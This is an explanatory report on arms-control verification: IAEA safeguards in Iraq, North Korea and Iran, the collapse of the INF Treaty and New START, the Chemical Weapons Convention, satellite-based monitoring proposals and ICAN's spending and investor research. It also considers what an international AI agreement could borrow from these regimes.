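Iraq did not declare all of its nuclear work to the agency. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council forced Iraq to accept much wider inspections, which uncovered a large secret weapons programme. Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium in several ways, including with giant electromagnets of a type the United States had used in the Second World War. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not routinely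 enter.

The agency's formal authority had always covered all of a country's civil nuclear material, declared or not. Mayhew and colleagues explain that in practice safeguards had concentrated on declared material in declared facilities, and that the agency needed more legal authority to look for anything else. It also needed to know where to look, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on AI governance, points out that the discovery of Iraq's programme depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

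South Africa built a few nuclear bombs, secretly dismantled them and then had to convince everyone that nothing was left. Inspectors were able to reconstruct the history of the programme because South Africa wanted them to succeed and gave them "any time, anywhere" access, which neither superpower had allowed under the INF Treaty.

In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement that helps inspectors check that a country's declarations are complete. Countries that sign it report on far more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and let inspectors visit places beyond the declared facilities and take environmental samples there. The protocol also covers visas, because a government that can delay an inspector's visa has warning of the visit.

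According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 countries with comprehensive agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For nearly all the rest, it could conclude this only about the declared material. Gathering enough evidence for the wider conclusion can take years, so the lack of one does not mean that the agency suspected a country of cheating.

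However, the protocol is voluntary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses the IAEA as a possible model for AI, notes that the most worrying states can therefore decline the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's government, for example, would have had strong reasons to refuse them.

### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. The following month the country told the agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than a bomb would need, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex to check this account.

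Plutonium from a reactor contains plutonium-241, which slowly decays into americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the amount in a sample shows when someone last purified the plutonium. The samples from Yongbyon pointed to several reprocessing operations between 1989 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same batch.

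The analysis proved the declaration false, but it could not show whether the missing plutonium was a few grams or enough for a bomb or two. The best evidence was probably in two waste sites that American satellites had photographed but North Korea had not declared. In February 1993 the agency asked to see them.

The agency requested access to the North Korean sites under its power to make a special inspection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the agency can use this power when it judges its existing information insufficient. North Korea said the sites were military and refused. In March it announced that it was leaving the NPT, and in April the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council.

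The agency can inspect and report but can't punish anyone, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Its 35-member board passes serious cases to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto either measure.

In May 1993 the Security Council passed a resolution that called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and let the inspectors in. The resolution imposed no sanctions, and China abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a month later, after direct talks with the United States. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors set aside the rods they could have used to work out the reactor's history. After a crisis in which the American government considered bombing Yongbyon, the two countries agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium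 production in return for fuel oil and new reactors.

The referral itself achieved little, although it helped turn a technical dispute into one that the US government had to deal with. IAEA inspectors at Yongbyon monitored the freeze, which lasted eight years and must have kept North Korea from obtaining a good deal of plutonium. The inspectors never got into the two waste sites. North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

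Inspectors detected North Korea's false declaration within months, using samples from a site the country had chosen to show them. Governments then had more than a decade to respond before its first nuclear test, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of verification.

### What an "IAEA for AI" would borrow

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours an international body that would monitor, and perhaps inspect, individual companies and computer clusters, as the IAEA does with individual plants. It contrasts this with an earlier proposal, modelled on civil aviation, for an organisation that would certify whole countries' regulation. Hatz finds that the "IAEA for AI" idea faces considerable criticism and that several proposals combine parts of the IAEA with parts of other bodies. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, opposes global control of AI, according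 to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026).

Much of the IAEA's procedure could carry over to AI. Data centres could have declarations, cameras and seals, and a compute threshold would serve roughly the same purpose as the significant quantity. Wasil and colleagues' comparison with four other arrangements supports having inspectors. The START treaties and the chemical weapons body, which governments modelled on the IAEA, had inspections, but the Biological Weapons Convention had none, and it took defectors to expose the Soviet programme. The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, only coordinates export controls, and a single member can block changes to its lists. The sample is small, and Wasil and colleagues report at least one suspected or proven violation under each of the five regimes, including Iran's secret programme under the IAEA,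 so although inspectors make cheating riskier, they don't prevent it.

The material balance is much harder to transfer to AI, because it depends on plutonium being in only one place at a time. A plant that ships 10 kg of plutonium has 10 kg less, but a company that sends its model weights abroad still has them. Its closing stock would match its books, so its "material unaccounted for" would be zero. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that an IAEA for AI has to solve this physical measurement problem, or it will copy the institution without the knowledge it relies on.

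Chips are easier, since inspectors can count them as they count fuel assemblies. But a training run does not use chips up, so inspectors could not detect a forbidden run by counting them. An AI inspectorate would also need to know what the chips had been used for. The closest nuclear parallel is the misuse of a declared reactor to make undeclared plutonium. The agency can monitor a research reactor for this by measuring the temperature and flow of its cooling water and calculating from these how much power the reactor has produced.

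A dangerous amount is also harder to define for AI compute than for nuclear material. The IAEA's significant quantities are the same in its 2001 and 2022 glossaries because the physics of a bomb did not change. A threshold in FLOP could be out of date within a year or two, because better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less compute.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* answers some of these doubts by pointing out that safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and became more intrusive as governments got used to them. That is true, but the Additional Protocol came 40 years after the agency's founding, and governments agreed to it only after Iraq had exposed the weakness of the old system. The companies that say they are close to automating AI research expect to do so in far less than 40 years.

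The NPT offered countries access to civil nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards. An AI agreement might offer access to advanced models or chips on similar terms, which could appeal to countries without leading AI companies of their own. The United States and China would have less to gain. They are also among the five nuclear powers whose civil facilities the IAEA inspects only by invitation. An AI agency that copied that arrangement would have the least power to inspect the two countries with the most advanced developers.

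## What happens when arms-control treaties come under strain?

An arms control agreement can fail because nobody detects the cheating, because nobody responds to it effectively, or because a party stops wanting the agreement. Undetected cheating explains little of what has gone wrong since 2018, although it is what designers of verification systems worry about most. Governments usually knew roughly what the other side was doing, and sometimes the other side had announced it.

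### The INF Treaty: a violation without a remedy

The American accusation of 2014 concerned the 9M729, a cruise missile that Russia fires from a truck. The INF Treaty let each side test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had exploited this exception by flying the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then firing the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but in his account the two together let Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a range the treaty banned.

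According to Coats, the tests began in the late 2000s, years before the United States made its accusation. The accusation still came before Russia put the missile into service, which American officials reported in 2017, so the United States had time to respond. It repeatedly raised the missile in meetings, restricted exports to the manufacturer and started research on a similar missile of its own, but none of this changed Russia's mind. Russia said the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres, just under the limit, and complained that American launchers at a missile-defence site in Romania could fire banned missiles.

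In January 2019, Russian officers showed foreign military attachés the canister and launcher of the 9M729 missile. The Americans did not attend, because looking at a missile's canister doesn't reveal its range. Inspection rights under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had expired long before, and the two sides never agreed on another way to determine the range. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

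Leaving the treaty was an odd way to punish Russia, because it made the Russian missile legal. The decision makes more sense if the United States also wanted to be free of its limits. President Trump had complained about China, which had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of the missiles it banned. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the US military tested a ground-launched cruise missile.

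### New START: the limits outlast the checks

The United States and Russia extended New START for five years in February 2021 and agreed that June to discuss what might follow it. According to Podvig (2024), their delegations met only three times before Russia invaded Ukraine and the United States paused the talks. The pandemic had already halted inspections for almost two years. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States.

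President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, accusing the Americans of seeking Russia's strategic defeat while trying to get into its nuclear sites. The treaty had rules for withdrawing but none for suspending, and the US government called the move legally invalid. Russia stopped sending data but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States withheld its own data in return.

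*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) cites an American assessment from January 2025, nearly five years after inspections stopped. It concluded "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. The assessment does not exclude a small excess, but it suggests that satellites and intelligence could still rule out large-scale cheating, which would have mattered most.

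New START allowed only one extension, so keeping its limits after February 2026 required a new agreement. Putin offered in September 2025 to observe them for another year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* mentions a reported arrangement to keep observing them, which neither president had approved and which might not have included any verification. The treaty then expired with no successor. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, names two main obstacles, neither of which had much to do with whether Russia was cheating: the war in Ukraine, and American worries that the US arsenal was too small now that China was expanding its own.

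### Iran: how inspectors lost track of the uranium

In 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, enough for power stations, while a bomb needs about 90 per cent. IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump left the deal in 2018 anyway, objecting among other things that some of the limits would expire, and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and by 2021 was enriching to 60 per cent.

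The deal contained an unusual enforcement clause called snapback. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) says that this restored six Security Council resolutions, which among other things require Iran to suspend enrichment. It also says that Iran has not let anyone verify whether it has done so.

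Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after Israel and the United States attacked the country's nuclear sites in June 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Just before the attack, it estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told UN Geneva (2026) that inspectors had sealed the material on their last visit but could not confirm that it was still there. The timeliness goal for such material is one month, but inspectors have not seen it for about a year and a half.

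Access improved for a while and then got worse. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors were back at many of the sites the strikes had missed. A second war began in February 2026. That June, the two sides signed a memorandum on ending it, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, but they mostly did not. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). When Grossi addressed the Council in October, Russia and China voted against putting the subject on the agenda, as Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* records.

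On 19 November, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that IAEA inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, The Times of Israel, 2026). The IAEA does not know the exact location of one enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the attack began (*Iran*, Libnanews, 2026). The same article notes that a failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

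Iran is legally required to admit inspectors whether or not the 2015 deal survives, because it remains a member of the NPT. The strikes wrecked Iran's three known working enrichment plants, but they also ended the best source of information about its uranium. That makes them an awkward precedent for anyone who wants force to back up inspections.

### A failed conference and some open departures

The NPT has no expiry date, because its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. They meet about every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended in May without an agreed text, although its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House. It was the third review in a row to fail. The members' obligations and the IAEA's inspections do not depend on a conference document, so the immediate damage was small. But the members lost another chance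 to agree on how the nuclear powers should keep their promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

Some countries have recently left other treaties altogether. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets, many of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel landmines, and all five had left by the end of February 2026.

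None of these countries had cheated. They all gave the required six months' notice and said they were withdrawing because Russia threatened them and had never joined either convention. Better inspections would have made no difference. When war looks likely, it is hard for a country to keep to a ban that does not bind its most dangerous neighbour.

Under the landmine convention, if a country is at war when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. Ukraine, which could not leave under that rule, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the text does not provide for suspension and several members objected.

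### What held, and the inspection nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the best record of destroying weapons. Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitored their destruction. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Other members tolerated the delay because the country was open about it and kept destroying its weapons.

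That success covers only what governments declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but its forces went on using chemical weapons. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to examine, several times the number Syria had declared. In March 2018, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Britain with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, months after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile. The British government blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

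Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can request a challenge inspection of any place in that member's territory, declared or not, though no government has ever done so. The accused government has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection.

One reason is the risk to the accuser, which may have to reveal how it knows where to look. The host can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site, and can cover equipment it considers sensitive. The delay may be long enough to remove a few litres of nerve agent. The inspectors would then find nothing, and a guilty government could present their report as proof of innocence. It could also demand an inspection in return. The United States weakened the principle further with a 1998 law that lets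 the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds.

Governments have also had less confrontational options than a challenge inspection. After the Novichok attack, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the substance, which required no access to Russia. In Syria, the organisation sent fact-finding missions to investigate alleged attacks. The longer governments go without a challenge inspection, the more drastic the first one will seem.

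The INF Treaty gave each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections, so neither had to accuse the other of a violation to use one.

Some less prominent arrangements have also survived. As of late 2025, according to Morić and Korda, the United States and Russia still notified each other of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. The IAEA drew safeguards conclusions for 179 states in its latest yearly round, even as the dispute over Iran continued.

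### Fewer new agreements with verification

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026), Wan, Tefera and colleagues at Uppsala University examined 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021. They found that governments created 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. Nearly 40 per cent of the 128 agreements had no oversight of any kind.

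The drop is real, but it somewhat overstates the decline. A new verified treaty counts only in the decade when governments conclude it, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has kept working ever since, so a second one isn't needed. "Independent" is also a loose description, since the examples include the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which relied on each side's own satellites.

The article first says that verification requires both sides to trust each other when they feel vulnerable. It later says that the most durable verification systems arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. The later explanation fits the INF Treaty better, because American and Soviet leaders did not need much trust to sign a treaty that would give them inspectors.

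### Could satellites replace the inspectors?

*Inspections without Inspectors*, which the Federation of American Scientists published three months before New START expired, starts from the assumption that Russia will not admit inspectors again soon. Morić and Korda propose keeping New START's limits and restarting its exchanges of data and notifications, while satellites take over from the people on the ground. The inspected country would help the satellites to see, which is why they call the method "cooperative technical means":

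- The inspecting side picks a missile silo and a time, and the host opens the silo door as the satellite passes over.
- The host takes the nose cover off a chosen missile so that a satellite can count the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads.
- Bombers and mobile launchers carry painted codes that are legible from orbit.
- At warhead stores, the host lays compacted sand or metal chains across the access roads. Radar satellites can detect very small changes in a surface between passes, so a truck would leave a trace.

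Satellites would have to photograph missile silos frequently. Loading a large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, according to an American estimate from 2000, so a longer gap between images could hide the whole operation. The images would also have to be sharp. Good commercial images show details down to about 30 centimetres, and Morić and Korda could not tell from one whether the objects in a submarine's open launch tubes were missiles or protective seals. Government images are sharper. A picture that President Trump posted in 2019 revealed that American satellites could capture details of 10 centimetres or less.

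Morić and Korda acknowledge that a satellite cannot tell a real warhead from a decoy and could miss the movement of a few weapons. They expect the chance of detecting violations to be lower at first than with inspectors. But they argue that large-scale cheating would still be visible, and that this kind of agreement is easier to reach.

Governments have sometimes accepted arms limits without inspections. The United States never ratified SALT II, the 1979 agreement on long-range weapons, but both sides observed it until 1986 without inspections. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) describes how President Kennedy questioned in 1962 whether the United States had to insist on inspection for every subject, and then accepted an uninspected ban on nuclear weapons in space. The Soviet side turned out to have been very wary of inspection demands. The space ban is a weaker precedent if neither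 government much wanted bombs in orbit anyway.

Morić and Korda would keep some of New START's cooperative measures, including the data exchanges, but give up inspections. People who thought the treaty too lax would presumably think even less of this version. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, had already argued that the treaty's verification was weaker than it appeared. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defended the treaty, arguing that its cooperative measures supplied information and context that satellites and intelligence could not.

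Another objection is that better monitoring can mean better spying. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines how satellites and AI might alter the balance between showing compliance and exposing secrets. Morić and Korda reply in effect that a camera hundreds of kilometres up can reveal only a limited amount. But Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay about AI agreements, that governments must also consider what a rival could later work out from stored data with better tools. One picture of a bomber's code is fairly harmless, but ten years of such pictures could show how many bombers are usually fit to fly and where they go in a crisis.

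The most serious difficulty may be political. Besides keeping inspectors out, Russia stopped sending data and notifications, which can be shared without any foreigner entering a base. The proposal needs Russia to start sending them again. The proposal would remove one obstacle to an agreement, but Russia would still need a reason to want one.

### Exit, expiry and enforcement in an AI agreement

An AI agreement would need an exit clause, because governments rarely give up the right to leave. Six months is a common notice period in arms control, but it may be too long or too short for AI, depending on how quickly a government could train a dangerous model once it was free to. A state could also prepare in secret and give notice only when it was ready. A longer notice period would not prevent that, but keeping inspectors in place until it ended would at least let the other side use the time.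 The Ukrainian case suggests that even a strict clause won't restrain a government that believes its survival is at stake.

An AI agreement would be safer if it and its inspections continued by default while the parties revised technical details, such as a compute threshold. The Chemical Weapons Convention already works this way. In 2019 its members added Novichok agents to its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals without renegotiating the treaty. A fixed end date is risky because relations may be bad when it arrives, as U.S.-Russian relations were when New START's did, but negotiators may be tempted to set an early one because AI changes so fast. Inspections also need to last as long as the limits they verify. The INF Treaty's ban was permanent, but its inspection rights ran out after 13 years.

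Enforcement is harder. Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on a series of increasingly severe penalties for it. The United States had no such series under the INF Treaty, and after five years of complaints its main options were to tolerate the missile or leave the treaty. Daley also warns that detecting a violation is of little use once a government has trained and copied the forbidden model. Penalties would therefore have to begin while a suspicious training run was still under way, probably before anyone had proof.

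Snapback shows that negotiators can design a penalty that no single country can veto. It restored the sanctions on Iran but could not make Iran admit inspectors. More intensive inspection, one of the penalties Daley suggests, has the same weakness because it needs the violator's cooperation. Daley also suggests suspending access to the other side's market, which does not need that cooperation. If that meant cutting off sales of advanced chips, a government could do it alone and within days, but it would hurt only a rival that still needed to buy them.

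## What does ICAN do, and does it audit anyone?

ICAN campaigns for governments to join the TPNW. With its partners, it also publishes research on what nuclear weapons cost, who builds and finances them, and which countries' policies conflict with the treaty. Voters, journalists and bank customers can use this research to hold governments, companies and investors to account, but nearly all of it comes from information that was already public. ICAN does not audit anyone as an accountant or an IAEA inspector does, because it has no right of access and no treaty gives it a role in verification.

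ICAN isn't neutral either, and doesn't claim to be. Organisations that want to join must pledge to support the treaty and identify publicly with the campaign, according to ICAN (2025).

### How a doctors' campaign got its treaty

ICAN grew out of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a federation of doctors' groups that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. After the 2005 NPT review conference ended without agreement, Ron McCoy, a Malaysian obstetrician in the federation, proposed a campaign modelled on the one that won a ban on landmines. The federation's Australian members launched it in Melbourne in 2007.

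ICAN is now a coalition of more than 700 organisations in 111 countries, legally based in Geneva. Eight to twelve of these organisations form a steering group, which sets strategy, raises money and supervises the executive director, currently the former Australian politician Melissa Parke. Each organisation in the steering group has one vote, regardless of its size, and can serve for no more than six years in a row. The other partners can choose which campaigns to join, but the steering group can expel any that work against the coalition's aims.

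Much of ICAN's work is ordinary lobbying. It advises new campaigners to find out what a politician cares about before a meeting and, if the politician represents a rural district, to raise the effect of nuclear weapons on agriculture. It also recommends bringing polls of each party's voters, because politicians are more interested in polls than in the details of disarmament.

ICAN's opportunity came around 2010, when the Red Cross and a group of governments that included Norway, Mexico and Austria began asking what a nuclear explosion would do to people and who would treat the injured. Until then, governments had mostly discussed nuclear weapons as a matter of security, on which the nuclear powers could claim to know best. Conferences on these questions followed in Oslo in 2013, then in Nayarit, Mexico, and Vienna in 2014. The evidence presented there suggested that no government or aid agency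 could cope with the casualties of even one bomb on a city. In Vienna, Austria promised to work towards filling the "legal gap" left by treaties that banned biological and chemical weapons but not nuclear ones, and more than 120 governments eventually endorsed that promise. ICAN coordinated the campaigners at the conferences and pressed delegates to start negotiating a ban, with or without the nuclear powers.

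NPT conferences work by consensus, so a single nuclear power can block a text. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and in December 2016 it voted 113 to 35 to open negotiations, which all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted. The finished treaty received 122 votes in favour on 7 July 2017, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining.

ICAN tells new campaigners that its efforts led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. That leaves out a good deal of work by diplomats and the Red Cross, but the Nobel committee also gave ICAN much of the credit. The treaty is still the best evidence that ICAN can influence governments, although none of the governments it influenced had nuclear weapons.

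### What the treaty bans, and who would check

The treaty, whose text appears in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, bans members from developing, testing, making, acquiring, possessing, transferring or using nuclear weapons, or threatening to use them. Members also may not let another country station such weapons on their territory, or assist or encourage anyone to do anything the treaty bans. The ban on assistance is the broadest, because it can apply to an ally that owns no weapons but helps to plan for their use. Governments cannot opt out of particular clauses. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice, twice what the landmine convention requires. Under both agreements, a member that is at war when the notice runs out stays bound.

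The treaty has no inspectors of its own. A member without nuclear weapons must keep any IAEA safeguards it already had, or accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement if it has none. It does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol, which is also optional under the NPT, so joining the ban does not change how closely most countries are inspected.

A nuclear-armed country could join the treaty in two ways. It could disarm first and then let an international authority confirm that the programme was gone. Or it could join while still armed, take its weapons off operational status at once, and submit a plan within 60 days for destroying them under verification. Members decided in 2022 that a country taking this second route would have ten years to finish. Either way, it would need IAEA safeguards strong enough to give credible assurance that it had no undeclared nuclear material, a stricter test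 than the one for countries that never had nuclear weapons.

The treaty does not name the international authority that would verify disarmament. Members must designate one, and if a nuclear-armed country joins before they do, the UN Secretary-General must call a special meeting. Members at the review conference in late 2026 still stressed the need to advance a verification mechanism, according to VNA's *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

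The drafters left this open because a detailed system would have been guesswork. Most of the countries at the negotiations had never handled a warhead, and those with experience did not attend. The gap makes no difference as long as no nuclear-armed country joins, but it would matter a great deal to one that was thinking of joining. Its government could not find out who would enter its weapons plants, what they would be allowed to see, or whether its rivals would face the same scrutiny. The INF Treaty settled such questions in advance, but the two sides still argued over the scanner at Votkinsk.

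### Estimating what nuclear weapons cost

ICAN has published an annual estimate of nuclear weapons spending since 2020. ICAN's *Premeditated* (2026) puts the total for the nine nuclear-armed states at $118.8 billion in 2025. The estimates come from very different kinds of evidence:

| Country | 2025 estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $69.2 billion | Money Congress allocated for warhead work, plus a Pentagon budget request |
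| China | $13.5 billion | 4% of estimated military spending |
| United Kingdom | $12.6 billion | Official accounts, minus the estimated cost of submarines without nuclear weapons |
| Russia | $9.5 billion | ICAN's 2021 estimate, increased by 6% a year |
| France | $7.7 billion | The deterrence line in the defence budget |
| India | $2.8 billion | 46% of the defence research budget, doubled |
| Pakistan | $1.5 billion | 10% of military spending |
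| Israel | $1.2 billion | 5% of military spending, adjusted to leave out recent wars |
| North Korea | $0.7 billion | 6% of military spending, assumed to be 35% of national income |

The American, British and French figures, which make up about three-quarters of the total, come mainly from budget documents and are reasonably solid, although a Pentagon request can differ from what is spent. The rest are closer to educated guesses. ICAN reports that Russian spending rose by 6 per cent in 2025, but it assumed that growth rate. The Chinese figure uses a share of military spending that other groups estimated in 2011 and 2020. China has been expanding its arsenal quickly, and if the true share is now 6 per cent, it spent about $20 billion instead of $13.5 billion. This method could not reveal a secret build-up, because it assumes the number that a build-up would change.

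The researcher who designed ICAN's method calls the findings "a best estimate" in Ploughshares' *Why What We Don’t Know About Nuclear Weapons Spending Is a Problem*, and blames government secrecy for the uncertainty. Nobody else publishes such an estimate every year, and ICAN explains its arithmetic, so readers can check it and will find some slips. The French chapter puts eight companies' earnings at €3.2 million, but the amounts listed below add up to about €3.2 billion. The headline increase of $16.8 billion is given as 19 per cent, but is closer to 16 or 17 per cent. The 19 per cent figure may compare the new total with the one published a year earlier.

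Some of the publication is campaign material. It converts the total into trees, vaccines and solar-powered homes, and calls the spending "premeditated mass murder". This doesn't make the budget figures wrong, but readers have to separate them from the argument.

### Following the investors

The Dutch peace organisation PAX and ICAN produce *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a series of reports on the companies that build nuclear weapons and the institutions that finance them. The Dutch consultancy Profundo does part of the research. The latest edition, *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder, 2026), examined 25 companies and found 301 banks, pension funds, insurers and other institutions with significant links to them between January 2023 and September 2025. These institutions held $709 billion in shares and bonds and had provided about $300 billion in loans and underwriting (helping a company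 sell new shares or bonds).

The researchers use company filings, annual reports, pension funds' lists of holdings and commercial financial databases. They also try to contact every institution so it can check its figures. An investor is listed if it owns at least 0.5 per cent of a company's shares or bonds. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Who invests?* explains that a limit of 0.1 per cent would have produced nearly 3,000 investors, mostly with tiny investments.

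The $709 billion is invested in whole companies, not just in their nuclear weapons work. ICAN itself estimates that Boeing gets 0.7 per cent of its revenue from nuclear weapons work, so a Boeing shareholder mostly owns a business in airliners and other military equipment. Muñoz and Snyder acknowledge that the companies do other things, but argue that money is hard to confine to one part of a business, because a loan for airliners frees the company's own funds for missiles. This is a fair reason to list the investor, but not to treat the whole sum as money for nuclear weapons.

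Coverage is also uneven. Most of the companies work on American, British or French weapons. Muñoz and Snyder found little public information about China and India, and Russian companies are missing because the state controls them or outsiders cannot identify them. A bank in Amsterdam can expect a letter from PAX about its American shares, but the financiers of a Russian missile plant cannot.

### Grading 197 governments

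The *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* comes closest to verification. Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that also clears landmines, manages the project, and the Federation of American Scientists supplies the estimates of arsenals. Like the older Landmine Monitor, the report compares each country's conduct with a treaty, clause by clause. The researchers rate TPNW members "compliant" or "non-compliant". Countries outside the treaty are not bound by it, so the researchers call their conduct "compatible" or "not compatible" with it.

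They judged that 152 countries acted in line with all the treaty's prohibitions in 2025 and that 43, all outside the treaty, did not. They rated the remaining two, Iran and Saudi Arabia, "of concern". The most common problem was assistance, which 38 countries gave. These included all 33 "umbrella states", which rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection.

The researchers also estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026, 144 fewer than a year earlier. The whole reduction came from the United States and Russia dismantling warheads they had already retired. But the number available for military use rose by 141, to 9,745, the ninth annual increase in a row.

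A reader might doubt the project's independence because the Austrian foreign ministry, which did as much as any government to create the treaty, pays for it, and two ICAN staff members contributed research. Still, at least one of its judgements went against the campaign's interests. The researchers concluded that in 2025 no country broke the treaty's ban on threatening to use nuclear weapons, because the aggressive talk they found was not legally a threat. Three months later, ICAN wrote in *Premeditated* that nuclear-armed states had made threats "increasingly in 2025", though it may have been using the word more loosely. The contrast still illustrates how public monitoring differs from campaigning, even when some of the same people do both.

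Public monitoring also gets worse when official verification does. While New START was working, the United States published both countries' totals of deployed warheads, and independent analysts could check their estimates against those totals. When Russia stopped supplying its data, both the analysts and the American government lost that check.

### Pledges from politicians and cities

More than 2,000 members of national and regional parliaments have signed ICAN's parliamentary pledge, which commits them to work for their country to join the treaty. ICAN's cities appeal, launched in 2018, asks city councils to declare their support. Paris, Berlin and Washington, D.C. are among those that have.

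These lists show who supports the treaty, but they are not evidence that anyone is complying with it. Cities do not own nuclear weapons or sign treaties. A parliamentarian who signs the pledge has made a promise that voters can bring up later, but the most prominent test so far is discouraging. Anthony Albanese signed the pledge while in opposition in Australia, and in 2018 he persuaded the Labor Party to make joining the treaty its policy. He became prime minister in 2022, but Australia had still not signed the treaty by March 2026.

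### Has it changed anyone's behaviour?

For several years, campaigners could cite a falling number of investors. Muñoz, in *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry*, reported that the number had fallen by a quarter since the treaty came into force in 2021. NTI's *Risky Business* reported a fall from 287 to 260 and described an "exodus of capital". That is a drop of only 9 per cent, so the two accounts must start from different years.

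The count then rose to 301, which is higher than NTI's starting point but lower than the roughly 350 implied by a fall of a quarter. Whether the decline has been fully or only partly reversed therefore depends on the starting year.

The number of investors listed is a poor measure of divestment. An investor that reduces its stake from 0.6 to 0.4 per cent drops off the list without having changed its policy, and one that buys no new shares can appear if the researchers add a company it already holds. The latest edition added two companies and dropped one. The value of the holdings is more informative, and it has not shown a mass withdrawal. The editions' totals for shares and bonds rose from $461 billion in 2022 to $477 billion, then $514 billion, and then $709 billion in 2025. Rising share prices probably explain much of the last increase, because these are market values. But investors leaving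 a stigmatised industry would not have kept so much of it.

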